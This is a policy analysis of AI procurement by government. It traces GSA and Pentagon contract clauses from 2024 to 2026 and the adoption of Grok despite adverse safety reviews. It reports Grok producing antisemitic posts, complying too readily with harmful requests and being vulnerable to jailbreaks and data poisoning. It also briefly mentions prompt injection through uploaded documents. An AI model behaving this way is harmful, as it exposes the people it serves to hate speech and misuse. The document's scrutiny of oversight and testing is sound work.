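The order also produced evidence. The supplier had to test its airbag system before delivery, and NHTSA would assess the results against federal safety standards. After delivery, NHTSA's investigators would examine crashes. GAO warned that the programme would not provide statistically significant data on deaths and injuries, but expected it to show whether the industry could produce airbags, how reliable they were and whether fleet drivers would accept them.

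The results were encouraging within those limits. In *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989* (Roberts, 1989), NHTSA's statistics centre counted 167 crashes in which airbags deployed in the Tempos or in police cars with retrofitted systems. It knew of no airbag that had failed to deploy as designed, and none of these crashes caused a severe or critical injury. Two airbags went off in parked, empty cars, which led to design changes in both systems. One driver died when a Tempo hit a heavy truck at a closing speed of about 95 miles per hour. The collision destroyed the car's electrical system before the sensors could trigger the airbag, but Roberts judged that the airbag could not have saved the driver.

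The purchase did less to create competition among suppliers. Ford was still the only US manufacturer offering airbags as an option in March 1986, when GSA announced that it would buy no airbag-equipped cars that year because it and Ford could not agree on a price. Even the federal government has little leverage over its only possible supplier. GSA later bought 1,500 of the 1987 model for $12 million, or $8,000 each, which brought its total to 6,500, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags*.

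Chrysler made driver airbags standard on six car lines in 1988, as Automotive Fleet's *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags* (1988) reported. The government's earlier order for a few thousand Ford Tempos may have helped, because it gave Ford an early customer and the whole industry some favourable crash records. But federal regulations due by the 1990 model year gave carmakers a much stronger reason to act than the order did.

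### The Orange Book and the problem of changing products

Computer security was harder to specify than a seat belt anchorage. The Pentagon tried to specify it in the 1983 *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. The document gave buyers requirements they could write into acquisition specifications, manufacturers guidance on what to build into commercial products, and users a way to measure how far to trust a system.

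The Orange Book sorted systems into four divisions, from D, for minimal protection, to A, for designs verified with formal mathematical methods. Class C2, in the second-lowest division, required each user to log in individually. The system had to control access for each named user, record security-related events for later audit, and prevent users from reading data that others had left in reused storage. Higher classes added controls based on the classification of the data and required stronger evidence that the design was sound.

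A buyer could therefore name a class in a tender and leave the technical judgment to specialist evaluators. But a rating, like a red-team result, covered only the version and configuration they had examined. A steering column stays the same after it passes a test, but a software company may release a new version while evaluators are still studying the old one. The buyer must then choose between an outdated product with a rating and a newer one whose security nobody has assessed.

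The agency's choice affects the vendor's incentives. If the agency takes the newer product, or waives the requirement because the rated one lacks a function it needs, the vendor learns that it can win the sale without waiting for a rating. If the agency insists on the older product, its staff have to do without the newer one until it is rated. GSA never faced that choice with door latches, because the rated car and the current car were the same.

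## US federal contract rules for AI, 2024 to 2026

Federal rules for buying AI leave much more to the buyer than the 1964 car law, which barred the government from buying any car that lacked a device GSA required. Between 2024 and 2026, OMB, GSA and the Pentagon gave officials new ways to demand evidence from vendors, test their models and stop using them, but did not settle how bad a test result had to be before an official acted on it.

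### From red-team results to "unbiased AI"

In 2024 an OMB memorandum came close to making red-teaming a condition of sale for some generative AI. Agencies buying it for general use across the whole organisation had to write contracts requiring the vendor to supply documentation of red-team results, according to Woolslayer in *New Guidance for Federal AI Procurement Embraces Red Teaming*. OMB also encouraged agencies to ask for documentation on nine categories of risk. Woolslayer is policy counsel at HackerOne, a security company that offers red-teaming and had recommended it to OMB, so he had reason to welcome the memorandum.

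Under that rule, a benefits agency buying an assistant for all its staff would have received red-team results even if its officials had not asked for them. But the nine categories were optional, so the results might have covered offensive language and left out fraud. Woolslayer also mentions no minimum result, so the agency could have bought the assistant after reading that half of all jailbreak attempts had worked.

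In April 2025, OMB replaced the 2024 memorandum with M-25-22, which sets out the steps of a purchase and puts more weight on the agency's own tests. An agency with skilled testers gets better evidence this way, because it can examine the configuration it will use and the vendor can't prepare for the questions. An agency without such staff might have been better off with a mediocre report from the vendor.

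The government then turned to political bias. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". A model must put factual accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty ("truth-seeking"), and it must not manipulate its answers in favour of an ideology ("ideological neutrality").

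OMB issued memo M-26-04 on 11 December 2025 to tell agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must obtain enough information from a vendor to judge whether its product complies with the principles, according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025). MeriTalk reported that agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement procedures, and that they had to give users a way to report outputs that violated the principles. OMB excluded models on national security systems, open-source models and models that contractors use incidentally for administration, according to Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*.

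The truth-seeking principle overlaps with safety, because a benefits assistant that invents an eligibility rule can cost a claimant money. Testing for invented answers is therefore useful. Neutrality is much harder to test, because people who disagree about politics will disagree about which answers are neutral. Neither principle covers fraud attempts such as hiding instructions to the assistant in an uploaded document.

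### GSA's first draft

GSA drafted standard terms for AI contracts, including some that would put the two principles into effect. It circulated an early version of the clause, 552.239-7001, in January 2026 and a fuller one in March (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). Most of the March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), concerns the government's data: who owns it, where a vendor may keep it and whether anyone may train a model on it. The terms on testing fill less than one of its nine pages.

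The draft became controversial partly because of its licence, which would have let the government use a vendor's system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The system could not have refused a request on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies", although the vendor would not have had to retrain the model to comply. The vendor's own usage limits would therefore have had little effect. The draft came only weeks after the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic over such limits.

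This term also makes safety tests harder to interpret. Suppose an agency asks a model to write an attack on the agency's own network, which is lawful, and the model refuses because its developer forbids help with hacking. A red-teamer would probably record the refusal as a success for the safeguards, but under the draft the agency could call it a breach of contract. In June, GSA narrowed the licence to the purposes and scope of work in each contract but kept the ban on discretionary refusals, as Letson and colleagues point out.

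The vendor would have had to provide, on request, "existing commercial documentation" sufficient to show compliance. GSA's list included system cards, known biases and limitations, performance metrics and the methods the vendor used to test for violations of the Unbiased AI Principles. It did not mention red-team results. An agency could have asked for them under a general heading about performance and risk, but because the requirement covered only "existing" documentation, a vendor that had never red-teamed its model could have replied that it had nothing to send. The government also could not have disclosed a vendor's confidential documents unless the law required it, so other buyers would have learned little from them.

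GSA gave the government stronger rights to run its own tests. The government could assess the system automatically, at any time, for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chose, and the vendor had to provide the tools. The tests would cover the system "as deployed and configured for government users", which addresses the problem that results for a bare model may not apply to the finished assistant.

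The government did not have to show vendors its benchmarks or methods, and it could choose whether to share the results. That secrecy guards against the gaming Tillipman expected, but it also means vendors can't run the same test before making an offer. The right to test covered only automated assessments, so an agency would have needed other authority to have people attack the system by hand.

If the results were bad, the government could suspend the system until the vendor had dealt with the problem. If the agency terminated the contract for cause over a breach of the Unbiased AI Principles, the vendor might also owe decommissioning costs. GSA attached those costs to no other breach, so a vendor could have owed more for a politically biased model than for one that gave out instructions for a weapon.

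### The June revision

GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) set out a revised draft on 17 June 2026, with comments open until 3 August. The revision applied only to large language models, whereas the March draft had covered all AI systems. GSA exempted models inside common commercial products, such as word processors, and models incidental to what the government was buying. It also confirmed that vendors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets.

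GSA proposed more protection for vendors against the consequences of a bad result. The proposal would cap decommissioning costs at a percentage of the contract's value, with the contracting officer setting the percentage at award. A vendor would owe these costs only if it had received specific written notice of its failure and had not fixed it. The government would also have to explain why it was terminating the contract.

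The notice would help a vendor that wanted to fix its model, since the vendor would learn what the government objected to. But if a vendor can wait for the notice and still avoid the decommissioning bill, it has less reason to pay for red-teaming before the sale. The 1964 law did not give carmakers a similar chance to fix faults after notice.

### The clause in force since October

GSA issued the clause on 28 September 2026, effective 19 October. It used a class deviation, an approved departure from its normal acquisition regulation for a whole category of contracts. The clause will remain GSA policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, as Will (2026) explained in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

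The clause applies to new GSA solicitations from the effective date, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, GSA also planned to add it on 6 November to its Multiple Award Schedule, the large set of standing contracts from which agencies order. An agency that buys through its own contract may not have these terms.

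Even within GSA's contracts, the clause applies only if the government is buying a product in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Chatbots, agents and AI-enabled document tools can all qualify. The clause would cover a benefits agency's claims assistant, for example. It does not normally apply if a contractor uses a model only in its own back office, such as to check its invoices, or if the model is incidental to the product.

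A narrower exemption covers "fully open" models, meaning those whose architecture, weights, code and data are all public. A main contractor does not have to pass on the clause's foreign-control requirements for these models. Open-weight models do not qualify because their developers publish the weights but not the training code and data. The exemption does not affect the government's right to test products built on either kind of model.

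| Term | March draft | June draft | Clause in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All AI capabilities | Language models that process government data | Products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Government testing | Automated, with undisclosed benchmarks | Automated, with undisclosed benchmarks | Automated |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
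| Decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped at a percentage still to be filled in | Capped at 25% of the affected order |
| Notice of weaker safeguards | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |

The government kept its right to run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and other factors, and it gained a broader right to suspend a model. Both drafts had tied suspension to performance problems that the vendor could fix, but Will reported that the government may now suspend use "at any time".

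This open-ended power makes suspension more likely and harder for the vendor to predict. An agency that finds an alarming jailbreak can switch the assistant off the same day without first proving that the vendor broke a particular promise. It can also switch the assistant off for reasons unrelated to safety. The vendor therefore has little to help it work out which faults would lose it the business.

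#### What a termination could cost

The 25% cap applies to the individual task or delivery order, not to the vendor's total sales to the government. If an agency terminates a $2 million order for cause, the vendor can owe up to $500,000 in decommissioning costs on top of the business it loses. On an order priced at $1, like those under the OneGov deals, it could owe at most 25 cents.

The cap limits what decommissioning costs can add to *L* in the deterrence condition, *p* × *L* > *C*, to a quarter of the order's value. A vendor with a 10% chance of losing the sale needed about $333 million at stake to justify a $33 million fix. If it also expected to pay the full 25%, an order of about $267 million would be enough. Few agencies place orders of that size for an AI assistant, so the penalty is unlikely to change a large vendor's decision.

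#### When the model changes

The Orange Book's evaluators struggled because products changed faster than they could rate them. GSA has dealt with the same problem in AI mainly by requiring contractors to give notice of changes. A contractor must give 30 days' written notice before it adds or replaces a language model, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). If the model's developer retires a version, a contractor that depends on that developer must tell the agency within five business days of learning of it and make its best efforts to provide access to the successor.

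Thirty days' notice gives an agency with a ready-made benchmark enough time to test the new model before its staff depend on it. Without the notice, an agency that tests quarterly, as Vought suggested, could use a changed model for almost three months before checking it. The contractor must notify the agency but does not have to wait for its approval.

The most useful notice for safety requires a contractor to report, within seven days, a material change that weakens safeguards, increases bias or makes the model's answers less truthful. GSA had included a similar duty in March, when the seven days began once the contractor identified the change. The weakness is that a contractor can't identify a change it hasn't looked for. One that reruns its jailbreak tests after every update will regularly find things it has to report, while one that runs no tests may honestly have nothing to report. The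 72-hour deadline for reporting material violations has the same weakness.

Legal 500 notes that contractors that build on somebody else's model remain responsible even when they don't control it, and may depend on its developer for news of changes. The clause requires contractors to pass its terms down to subcontractors, but only to those that handle government data. That limit is sensible for protecting data but works less well for safety, because a model's resistance to jailbreaks depends on the developer's training whether or not the developer handles government data. A developer whose model runs entirely on the contractor's own servers might have no duty under the clause to reveal that a new version is easier to jailbreak.

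Agencies also get better records of what an assistant did. According to MeriTalk, a system that reasons, retrieves documents or acts in several steps must provide a summary of the steps it records, including an audit trail. The vendor does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning. Investigators could use the trail to find a mistake made partway through a task that seemed to end well. Kapoor warned that outcome tests can miss this kind of error.

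#### No pass mark

GSA set no pass mark in the March draft, and none appears in the law firms' comparisons of the later versions. Woolslayer and Fox Rothschild describe none in the OMB memoranda either. Two agencies could therefore get the same jailbreak rate for the same assistant on the same benchmark, and the rules would allow one to suspend it and the other to renew its contract.

GSA could have required each agency to state its own threshold in the solicitation. That would have told vendors what result would lose them the sale, and let the threshold vary with the tool and with current jailbreaks. There are good reasons not to put a single number in the clause itself. A threshold based on this year's jailbreaks might be useless against next year's, and the right level for a tool that edits letters would be far too lax for one that decides claims. Vendors would also do only enough to meet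 the number.

### Objections and GSA's response

Contractors objected mainly to the clause's scope and the cost of complying. In April the Coalition for Government Procurement (2026) warned that the March draft would hamper agencies' access to innovation and leave the government "less, not more, secure". It complained that GSA had not defined the "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" the clause applied to, and that GSA appeared to want the clause in every Multiple Award Schedule contract. GSA largely accepted this point, narrowing the clause to language models in June and adding the "material feature" test in September.

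In August the Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but still thought some duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models (PSC 2026). It also asked GSA to phase in the requirements. GSA published the final text three weeks before it took effect, whereas in 1965 it had given carmakers 15 months. Contractors can rewrite supplier agreements faster than carmakers can retool a factory, but three weeks is very little time to build a testing programme.

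Nvidia had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA moved in that direction when it limited the duties it passes down to subcontractors. Palantir, the data analytics company, wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements in the final version but thought parts of it could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government, according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

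Civil-liberties groups worried more about what officials might do with the tests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other organisations had objected to the Unbiased AI Principles in a joint letter. GSA removed most of the language about the principles from the final clause, including the explicit ban on partisan judgments. Contractors now have to make "reasonable efforts" to configure a model to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar, welcomed the change and said it reflected how unworkable the requirement had been, technically and contractually. She also noted that the executive order limited what GSA could do while it remained in force.

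The shorter clause no longer lists the principles, but vendors must still provide documents and testing methods related to them on request, and the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, supported testing for bias but did not know what that phrase meant. She feared that officials could use it to reject vendors whose models produced content the officials disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the new clause left less room for political misuse, but that an official could still try to coerce a vendor.

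Their concern is also a reason to doubt that the clause will deter unsafe models. Officials can use the same benchmark rights and suspension power to penalise either a dangerous fault or an unwelcome political answer. If they mostly penalise political answers, vendors will spend their testing budgets on checking for those.

In a general reply to the critics, a GSA spokesperson told Will that the agency had been "highly collaborative" and was using feedback to reduce duplicated work, clarify obligations and make the clause more commercially workable. At the July listening session, officials had asked for suggestions that would protect the public's data while letting agencies adopt AI quickly and confidently, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Those aims explain much of the final text. GSA was writing a data-protection clause that vendors would accept, and safety testing was a small part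 of it.

### The Pentagon's version

The Pentagon issued its own guidance on unbiased AI in October 2026. John Tenaglia, who heads its contracting policy, told staff that compliance with the executive order and OMB's memorandum was mandatory. He supplied template language for solicitations and contracts but let each part of the department adapt it to the complexity and risk of a purchase, according to MeriTalk.

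Vendors may have to provide an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model or system, materials for users and a way to report outputs that seem to violate the principles. Officials may ask for evaluations but don't have to, so a cautious programme office could obtain a full red-team report, while a hurried one could accept only a usage policy and a short model card.

According to Tenaglia, if an analyst reports an answer that looks politically slanted, the department can send the contractor written notice, and the contractor then has 15 business days to respond. The terms on unbiased AI count as material requirements of the contract, so the department has grounds to act if the contractor does not correct the problem.

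This complaints procedure suits faults that an honest user notices and wants to report. It would do little about jailbreaks, because a person who has tricked a model into writing malware has no reason to tell the contracting officer. Testers have to look for those failures deliberately, which the procedure does not require. OMB's memorandum also excludes national security systems, so it does not cover models on many of the systems where a failure could do the most harm.

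Officials who use this guidance are also under pressure to move quickly, because Hegseth had told them in the January 2026 AI strategy that slowness was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Since they can choose how much evidence to request, they will probably request less.

The Pentagon has also reduced its capacity to produce its own evidence. Its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees trials of military systems in realistic conditions. According to the AI Now Institute, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, said after the Pentagon's four AI awards of July 2025 that the department had recently cut the director's office in half. She saw the cut as a sign that the Pentagon wanted to adopt AI faster, without the rigorous checks it had used since the 1980s.

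Khlaaf argued that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the Pentagon had spent on the four awards. Judging from public information and the latest evaluation results, she thought the companies' models would probably fall short of the usual defence thresholds for critical military support. She accepted that some experimental and research contracts do not need such assessments. The Pentagon could say that the awards fall into this category, since Tillipman describes Anthropic's as a prototype agreement. But Khlaaf pointed out that the department had announced them as a way to address "critical national security challenges", and argued that such work needs testing even at an early stage.

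## Grok: adverse reviews, then adoption

Federal rules leave officials to decide what to do about a bad test result. Between November 2024 and February 2026, reviewers at the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon and GSA raised concerns about Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Their warnings reportedly kept Grok out of some Pentagon offices and off GSA's trial platform, but other officials chose to go ahead. GSA offered Grok to every federal agency in September 2025, and the Pentagon opened it to its workforce in August 2026.

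The reviews are not public. Most information about them comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, while official announcements confirm most of the later agreements and launches.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | NSA review raises security concerns about Grok | Unnamed people |
| Before January 2025 | Pentagon's AI office declines to use Grok | Unnamed people |
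| July 2025 | Grok gives antisemitic answers; Pentagon awards xAI a contract | Public posts and announcements |
| Summer 2025 | GSA deal collapses; White House wants Grok restored | Unnamed employees and leaked emails |
| September 2025 | GSA completes a deal and finds Grok 4 acceptable | Official release for the deal; unnamed official for the finding |
| By February 2026 | GSA team reports unsafe behaviour | Quotation from an internal report |
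| February 2026 | Pentagon agrees to classified use | Unnamed defence official |
| May 2026 | Pentagon announces eight classified-network agreements | Official release |
| August 2026 | Grok launches on GenAI.mil | Official announcement |

### The first refusals

The NSA reviewed several language models in November 2024. People familiar with the classified review told the Journal that it raised security concerns about Grok that did not apply to other models, including Anthropic's Claude. They said the result deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok.

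If they are right, the NSA's test partly worked as a deterrent, because officials elsewhere learned the result and some of them avoided the product. But there is no public sign that the NSA told xAI what it had found, so xAI may not have known what to fix.

Under President Biden, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office also declined to pursue any use of Grok. According to the Journal's sources, officials found it hard to trace the model's training data, thought its safeguards were weak and believed it did not follow federal standards for responsible AI. They also thought xAI had done too little red-teaming. This counted against xAI, which gives companies a reason to test their models before approaching the government. GSA's draft terms of March 2026, which asked only for existing documents, would have given them less reason to do so.

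These accounts appeared more than a year after the events, during a dispute over which AI companies the Pentagon should use. Some of the sources may have wanted to stress Grok's faults.

Grok was also entering government by other routes. Reuters' *Musk's Grok AI use in US govt sparks privacy, ethics concerns* (2025) cited sources who said that Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was using a customised version to analyse government data without full authorization from the agencies. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* reported that DOGE also told officials at the Department of Homeland Security to use Grok before the department had approved it. A contracting office's refusal to buy a tool has little effect if another team can bring it in without approval.

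### A contract won and a deal lost

GSA came close to a deal for Grok in the summer of 2025. Its officials met xAI on 4 June, and its leaders' enthusiasm afterwards baffled their staff, according to Futurism's summary of a Wired investigation. One employee told Wired that staff kept asking, "Are you sure?" An xAI customer agreement posted by the reseller Carahsoft supports part of this account. It contained the words "GSA Approved 6.26.25", according to FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*.

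In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X, Musk's social network. xAI apologised and blamed a code update, which it later told members of Congress was "unintended", according to Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats question Pentagon's use of Grok AI given record of antisemitism* (2026). Musk instead said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", according to Branch's *The US Government's Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI* (2025). The difference matters to a buyer because an agency can replace a bad instruction in the system prompt with its own, but a model that complies too readily may remain easy to misuse under any prompt.

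Within days of the posts, the Pentagon awarded xAI its contract through the same office that had refused Grok under Biden. In a later letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cited an NBC News report in which a former defence employee described xAI as a late addition to the four companies chosen. The timing suggests that officials had largely settled the award before the posts appeared, so the award is weak evidence that they considered the failure and judged it unimportant. However, they did not delay the announcement, although they could have.

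GSA's leaders seem to have remained keen in the week after the posts, when they were still asking "Where are we on Grok?", according to an employee quoted in Technology Magazine's *Revealed*. The planned deal then fell through. By mid-August, GSA had reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic but not with xAI, and Carahsoft no longer listed Grok among its federal products.

Two of Wired's sources believed the antisemitic posts were the reason. GSA did not confirm this, and told FedScoop that it was still evaluating a range of models. Another possible reason is President Trump's public quarrel with Musk in June, during which Trump threatened to cancel all the government contracts held by Musk's companies (Fortune, 2025). But the Pentagon made its award to xAI only a month later, so the quarrel did not stop every agency from buying.

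If Wired's sources are right, xAI lost a sale because of a bad result, at least for a time. The result was unusually easy to act on because Grok had failed in public, and nobody at GSA needed a red-team report to learn about it.

### How GSA tests a model

Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, described the agency's testing procedure in August 2025 in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. The safety team first tests a model without a system prompt to see how it behaves by default, then with an ordinary system prompt and with a "negative" one, which presumably pushes the model towards bad behaviour. The tests cover performance and harm, including how well a model withstands attacks and whether it produces hate speech. The team takes the results to a safety board, which considers whether the model "family" meets its standards.

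Testing all three conditions helps to separate the model's faults from those of the product around it. Suppose a hypothetical model gives hateful answers to 2% of hostile questions under an ordinary system prompt, 30% without one and 80% under a negative one. Reports on this model could be reassuring or alarming, depending on which condition was tested. An agency that controls the system prompt might accept the 2% rate, but one whose staff can write their own prompts, or whose assistant reads documents from strangers, should worry about the other two.

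Whitman did not say how GSA weighs the three conditions or what score a model needs to pass. FedScoop found a red-teaming tool called ViolentUTF in GSA's public code repository, with a guide covering toxicity and misinformation. GSA would not say whether its own evaluations tested for misinformation.

GSA gets commercial models through large cloud providers and runs them in its own infrastructure. Whitman said Grok 3's arrival on Microsoft's cloud had made it possible to study the model. GSA therefore probably tested a version without all the instructions and filters that xAI uses on X, so the results may not apply to xAI's finished product.

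Approving whole model families saves time, but two models with similar names may fail in different ways. Even a single model can change suddenly, as Grok did when someone at xAI altered its instructions. GSA would need to repeat its tests after each change for the approval to be reliable.

### The September approval

Before GSA announced a deal, the White House wanted Grok back on the agency's schedule, presumably the Multiple Award Schedule. Josh Gruenbaum, who heads GSA's Federal Acquisition Service, told staff in an email that "Grok/xAI needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH". Wired obtained the email, and Landymore quoted it in Futurism. It is strong evidence that GSA's leadership was acting under pressure, but it does not show that anyone asked the safety team to change a result.

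On 25 September 2025, GSA announced an agreement with xAI to offer Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents per agency until March 2027. xAI also promised to provide engineers to help agencies install the models. In its release, GSA promised "secure access to advanced reasoning models" but did not mention safety tests. In the same release, Musk thanked "President Trump and his administration" for opening every agency to xAI.

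An unnamed GSA official described the tests in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. The safety team examined Grok 3 and Grok 4 for systemic bias, tried to reproduce the July failures and looked for their root cause. Data scientists from the Office of the Chief Data Officer helped. The team gave its results to that office, which decided that Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines.

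That finding is narrower than a declaration that Grok was safe. The guidelines may have required particular prompts, filters or uses, and agencies that ordered Grok for themselves might not have followed them. The official mentioned no separate test of Grok 4 Fast, so GSA may have relied on its approval of the model family. The office that made the decision had also contributed staff to the tests, which isn't improper but is a weaker check than review by an independent board.

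White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had recently told a Senate hearing that Grok's antisemitic answers were the kind of behaviour the executive order on "unbiased" AI was meant to prevent. Branch, of the consumer group Public Citizen, thought that admission should have led to a pause. GSA could reply that it had since investigated the failure and tested a newer model. Without the test results, outsiders can't tell whose case was better.

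### New warnings and a classified agreement

In January 2026, Hegseth announced that Grok would join the Pentagon's networks. At the time, regulators in several countries were investigating sexualised images of women and children that people had made with Grok. Six Democratic senators, led by Jon Ossoff (2026), wrote to Hegseth on 9 February to question the decision. xAI limited its image tools to paying customers, which reduced the number of people who could make such images but is not evidence that the model had become better at refusing.

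GSA's testers had meanwhile reached a much less favourable view of Grok, and by late February a GSA team had circulated a report on its safety problems to senior officials. According to the Journal, which quoted the report, the failures showed "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" and were not confined to rare cases. People who had reviewed Grok in government also told the newspaper that in recent tests it was more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which false or manipulated data corrupts the material a model draws on for its answers.

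This report does not necessarily contradict the September decision. Grok 4 could have behaved acceptably with an ordinary system prompt and badly without one, in which case GSA's choice of configuration would determine whether the model passed. The team may also have found faults that its earlier tests missed.

GSA let agencies buy Grok but did not make it available to try on USAi. The Journal's sources attributed its absence largely to safety concerns. GSA officials had recently been told to display xAI's logo on the site, even though it offered models only from Anthropic, Google and Meta. Gruenbaum told the Journal that GSA had followed its procedures and remained determined "to keep it on schedule".

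No later public report appears to confirm that Grok has joined USAi. Its absence would now matter more to agencies that leave their testing to GSA. The platform began charging in September, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026). *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (Bracken, 2026) reports that GSA's pitch to paying agencies is that it will handle acquisition and testing for them.

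A team led by Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, had sent memos up the chain of command about Grok's safety and whether it met government ethics standards. Johnson left in mid-February. People familiar with the matter said he left partly because safety had become an afterthought in the rush to adopt AI. When the Journal asked, Johnson pointed to a public post that praised his team and mentioned "impossible situations", but he did not confirm that Grok was a reason for leaving.

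About a week later, a defence official confirmed that xAI had signed an agreement to put Grok on classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). xAI had accepted the Pentagon's demand to allow "all lawful use". Claude was the only model then available on those systems, and the Pentagon was threatening to exclude Anthropic for refusing the same terms.

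The Pentagon confirmed a wider set of agreements on 1 May in the War Department's release *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. It named eight companies, including SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. The networks handle secret and more restricted information. The release mentioned "lawful operational use" and faster decisions, but not what tests the models had passed.

### Launch on GenAI.mil

On 31 August 2026, the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its internal portal for commercial AI assistants. Both had clearance at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). That clearance does not resolve the GSA team's concern that Grok complied too readily with harmful requests.

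Axios had reported in February that Grok was already available on the military's unclassified systems. Axios may have meant a system other than GenAI.mil, because Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that same week that the department looked forward to deploying Grok there.

The Pentagon described ordinary office uses, such as market research for buyers and supply chain work for logistics staff. In its launch announcement, covered by MeriTalk, it said a second and third assistant would end "vendor lock", or dependence on a single supplier. More than 1.7 million people had used the portal by then.

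Grok reached the general public through a government website a month later. America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions about federal services, runs on Gemini and Grok, according to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together*. Trump ordered GSA to help establish the site. Joe Gebbia, the government's chief design officer and the public face of the project, also sits on the board of Tesla, another of Musk's companies, as TVN24's *Biały Dom uruchamia rządowego chatbota* noted. Someone who asks America.gov about a benefit may depend on a model that GSA staff could not try on USAi seven months earlier. The site's designers may have put strong controls around Grok, but the public has no test results to judge them by.

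### What the bad results cost xAI

The collapse of the first GSA deal delayed xAI by weeks. Because the price was nominal, xAI lost almost no direct revenue. The delay also gave rivals some time to win over federal employees, which may have mattered more.

Agencies have made little use of Grok since. Reuters examined the government's 2025 inventories and found more than 400 AI uses that named a vendor. Only three involved Grok, compared with 234 for products based on OpenAI's models, 33 for Google's and 26 for Claude. All three Grok uses were limited tests or pilots. Two other agencies used it for tasks such as first drafts and social media posts.

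These figures probably understate Grok's appeal, because GSA's offer began only in late September 2025, many agencies left the vendor's name blank, and the inventories exclude the Pentagon. But Reuters found other signs of weak demand. In April 2026, xAI lost a bid to build a product for the Department of Veterans Affairs because Grok did not meet the department's requirements, according to a person familiar with the matter. It isn't clear whether those requirements concerned safety.

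Grok's low use may have more to do with its quality than its safety. A Pentagon source told Reuters that many staff preferred other companies' tools, partly because Grok was "just not the best model out there". Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who formerly worked on the Pentagon's AI strategy, told the Journal that he did not think Grok matched Claude in the abilities the department needed. If the Department of Agriculture's sponsorship helps Grok win a high-level FedRAMP authorization, more agencies could buy it, but that would not make their staff prefer it.

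Private companies were also slow to adopt Grok. Netskope, which monitors corporate web traffic, told Reuters that Grok's use had fallen from a peak of five in every 1,000 users to two. Vineet Jain, the head of a business software company, thought weak federal demand would worry corporate buyers. But there is no evidence that these companies were reacting to the government's reviews, most of which they could not have seen before February.

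### Why officials adopted Grok anyway

Testers had found faults, senior officials had received their warnings, and the government had other models to choose from. Any explanation of the government's adoption of Grok has to cover three separate decisions: the GSA deal in September 2025, the classified agreement in February 2026 and the launch on GenAI.mil in August 2026.

The simplest explanation is that Grok improved. The NSA reviewed it in November 2024, and GSA was buying Grok 4 ten months later, so the NSA's concerns may have been out of date. GSA's September finding supports this explanation. The later GSA report counts against it, as do the high success rates xAI itself reported for some attacks on Grok 4.20 in 2026. Improvement could explain why GSA approved a sale in September, but it does not explain why the Pentagon moved Grok onto classified systems after new warnings.

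Officials may have decided instead that they could control the model. An agency can restrict who uses Grok, filter its answers and block its access to certain tools. The phrase "unguarded configurations" suggests that Grok behaved better when GSA added safeguards, but not how much better. The Pentagon has not said what safeguards it uses. Common Cause (2026), an advocacy group, claimed in a letter to Congress that xAI, OpenAI and Google had agreed to lift their "standard safeguards" for the military's unclassified systems. Those safeguards may be contractual limits rather than technical filters. If they include filters, the Pentagon's version could be easier to misuse than the public one.

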